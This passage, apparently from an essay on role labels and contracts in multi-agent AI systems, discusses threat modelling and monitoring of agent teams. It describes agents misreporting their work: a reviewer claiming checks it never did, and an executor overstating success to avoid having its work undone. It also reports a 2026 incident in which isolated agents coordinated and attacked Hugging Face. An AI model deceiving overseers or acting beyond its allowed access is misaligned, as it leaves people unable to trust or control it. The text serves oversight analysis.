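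A reviewer that claims to have checked the working is an example of this. An overseer could probably tell more easily whether it had done so if the reviewer had to do something observable, such as run a test whose output the software records. A shortcut that a model picks up in training, as the reader did when it stopped relying on its passages, would still be hard to see from its actions.

### Role names in security guides

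Security analysts use role names to work out what could go wrong. In their proposed additions to OWASP's guide, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe threats through short scenarios about planners, executors and verifiers. These scenarios help an analyst ask suitable questions about each agent, but if an agent's role name is wrong, the analyst will ask the wrong ones. The table gives one of their scenarios for each role and an example of something an analyst could miss.

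| Name | Threat in the proposed guide | What an analyst could miss if the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Forces a task through despite the verifier's objections | The agent also carries out tasks, so it can act without involving an executor |
| Executor | Overstates its success to the verifier to avoid having its work undone | The agent also delegates, so its misunderstandings can spread to others |
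| Verifier | Always accepts the executor's output | The agent also edits the output, so no agent checks the final version |

The scenarios are anticipated threats, not incidents with known frequencies. Several of them involve relations between agents, so one wrong label can affect the analysis of the whole team. If the "verifier" is really a second executor, the analyst will count a safeguard that doesn't exist and miss a source of errors.

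An agent's risk depends less directly on its role label than on the tools it can use, the information it can read and what the software does with its output. A verifier that can only write comments is relatively safe even if it ignores its contract, unless other agents act on its comments. One that can also delete files is dangerous even if it has never done so. An analyst can read permissions from the configuration, so a threat model should start from those and use the role names to organise the results.

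A diagram can also omit functions that agents create for themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation in which the company had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent made itself a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and how the recipients delegated parts of them to other agents. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", part of the coordinator's name, referred to a stage of a project.

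### The case for keeping labels

Role labels make long records easier to read. Someone investigating a wrong answer can go to the reviewer's messages first and see whether they contain any checking. If the agents were called "agent 1" to "agent 12", the investigator would first have to work out which one was supposed to check. The label saves this time even if the reviewer did nothing, because the investigator finds that out right away.

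A label backed by a contract also gives people a standard for judging what an agent did. An agent that approves an answer without redoing the calculation has failed if its contract required that step, but not if its only job was to check the format. A verifier that starts to execute tasks is a warning sign only because someone has specified that verifiers shouldn't.

Work by He and colleagues supports this argument. In one test, they kept the record of a run unchanged but gave RGE a different task to compare it with. The deviation score rose, as it should, and it separated matching from mismatched tasks almost perfectly (the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The same conduct can suit one task and deviate from another, so a monitor needs a statement of what the agent was supposed to do. Three of the comparison methods judged general safety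 without such a statement, and they detected almost no pseudo-consistency, even when they could read the whole record.

This is a stronger argument for contracts than for names. The label "reviewer" doesn't specify whether the agent should check the method, the arithmetic or only the format, so two overseers could judge the same message differently. A contract can state a duty that an overseer can compare with the log, such as "Recalculate the result before reading the executor's answer, and record both."
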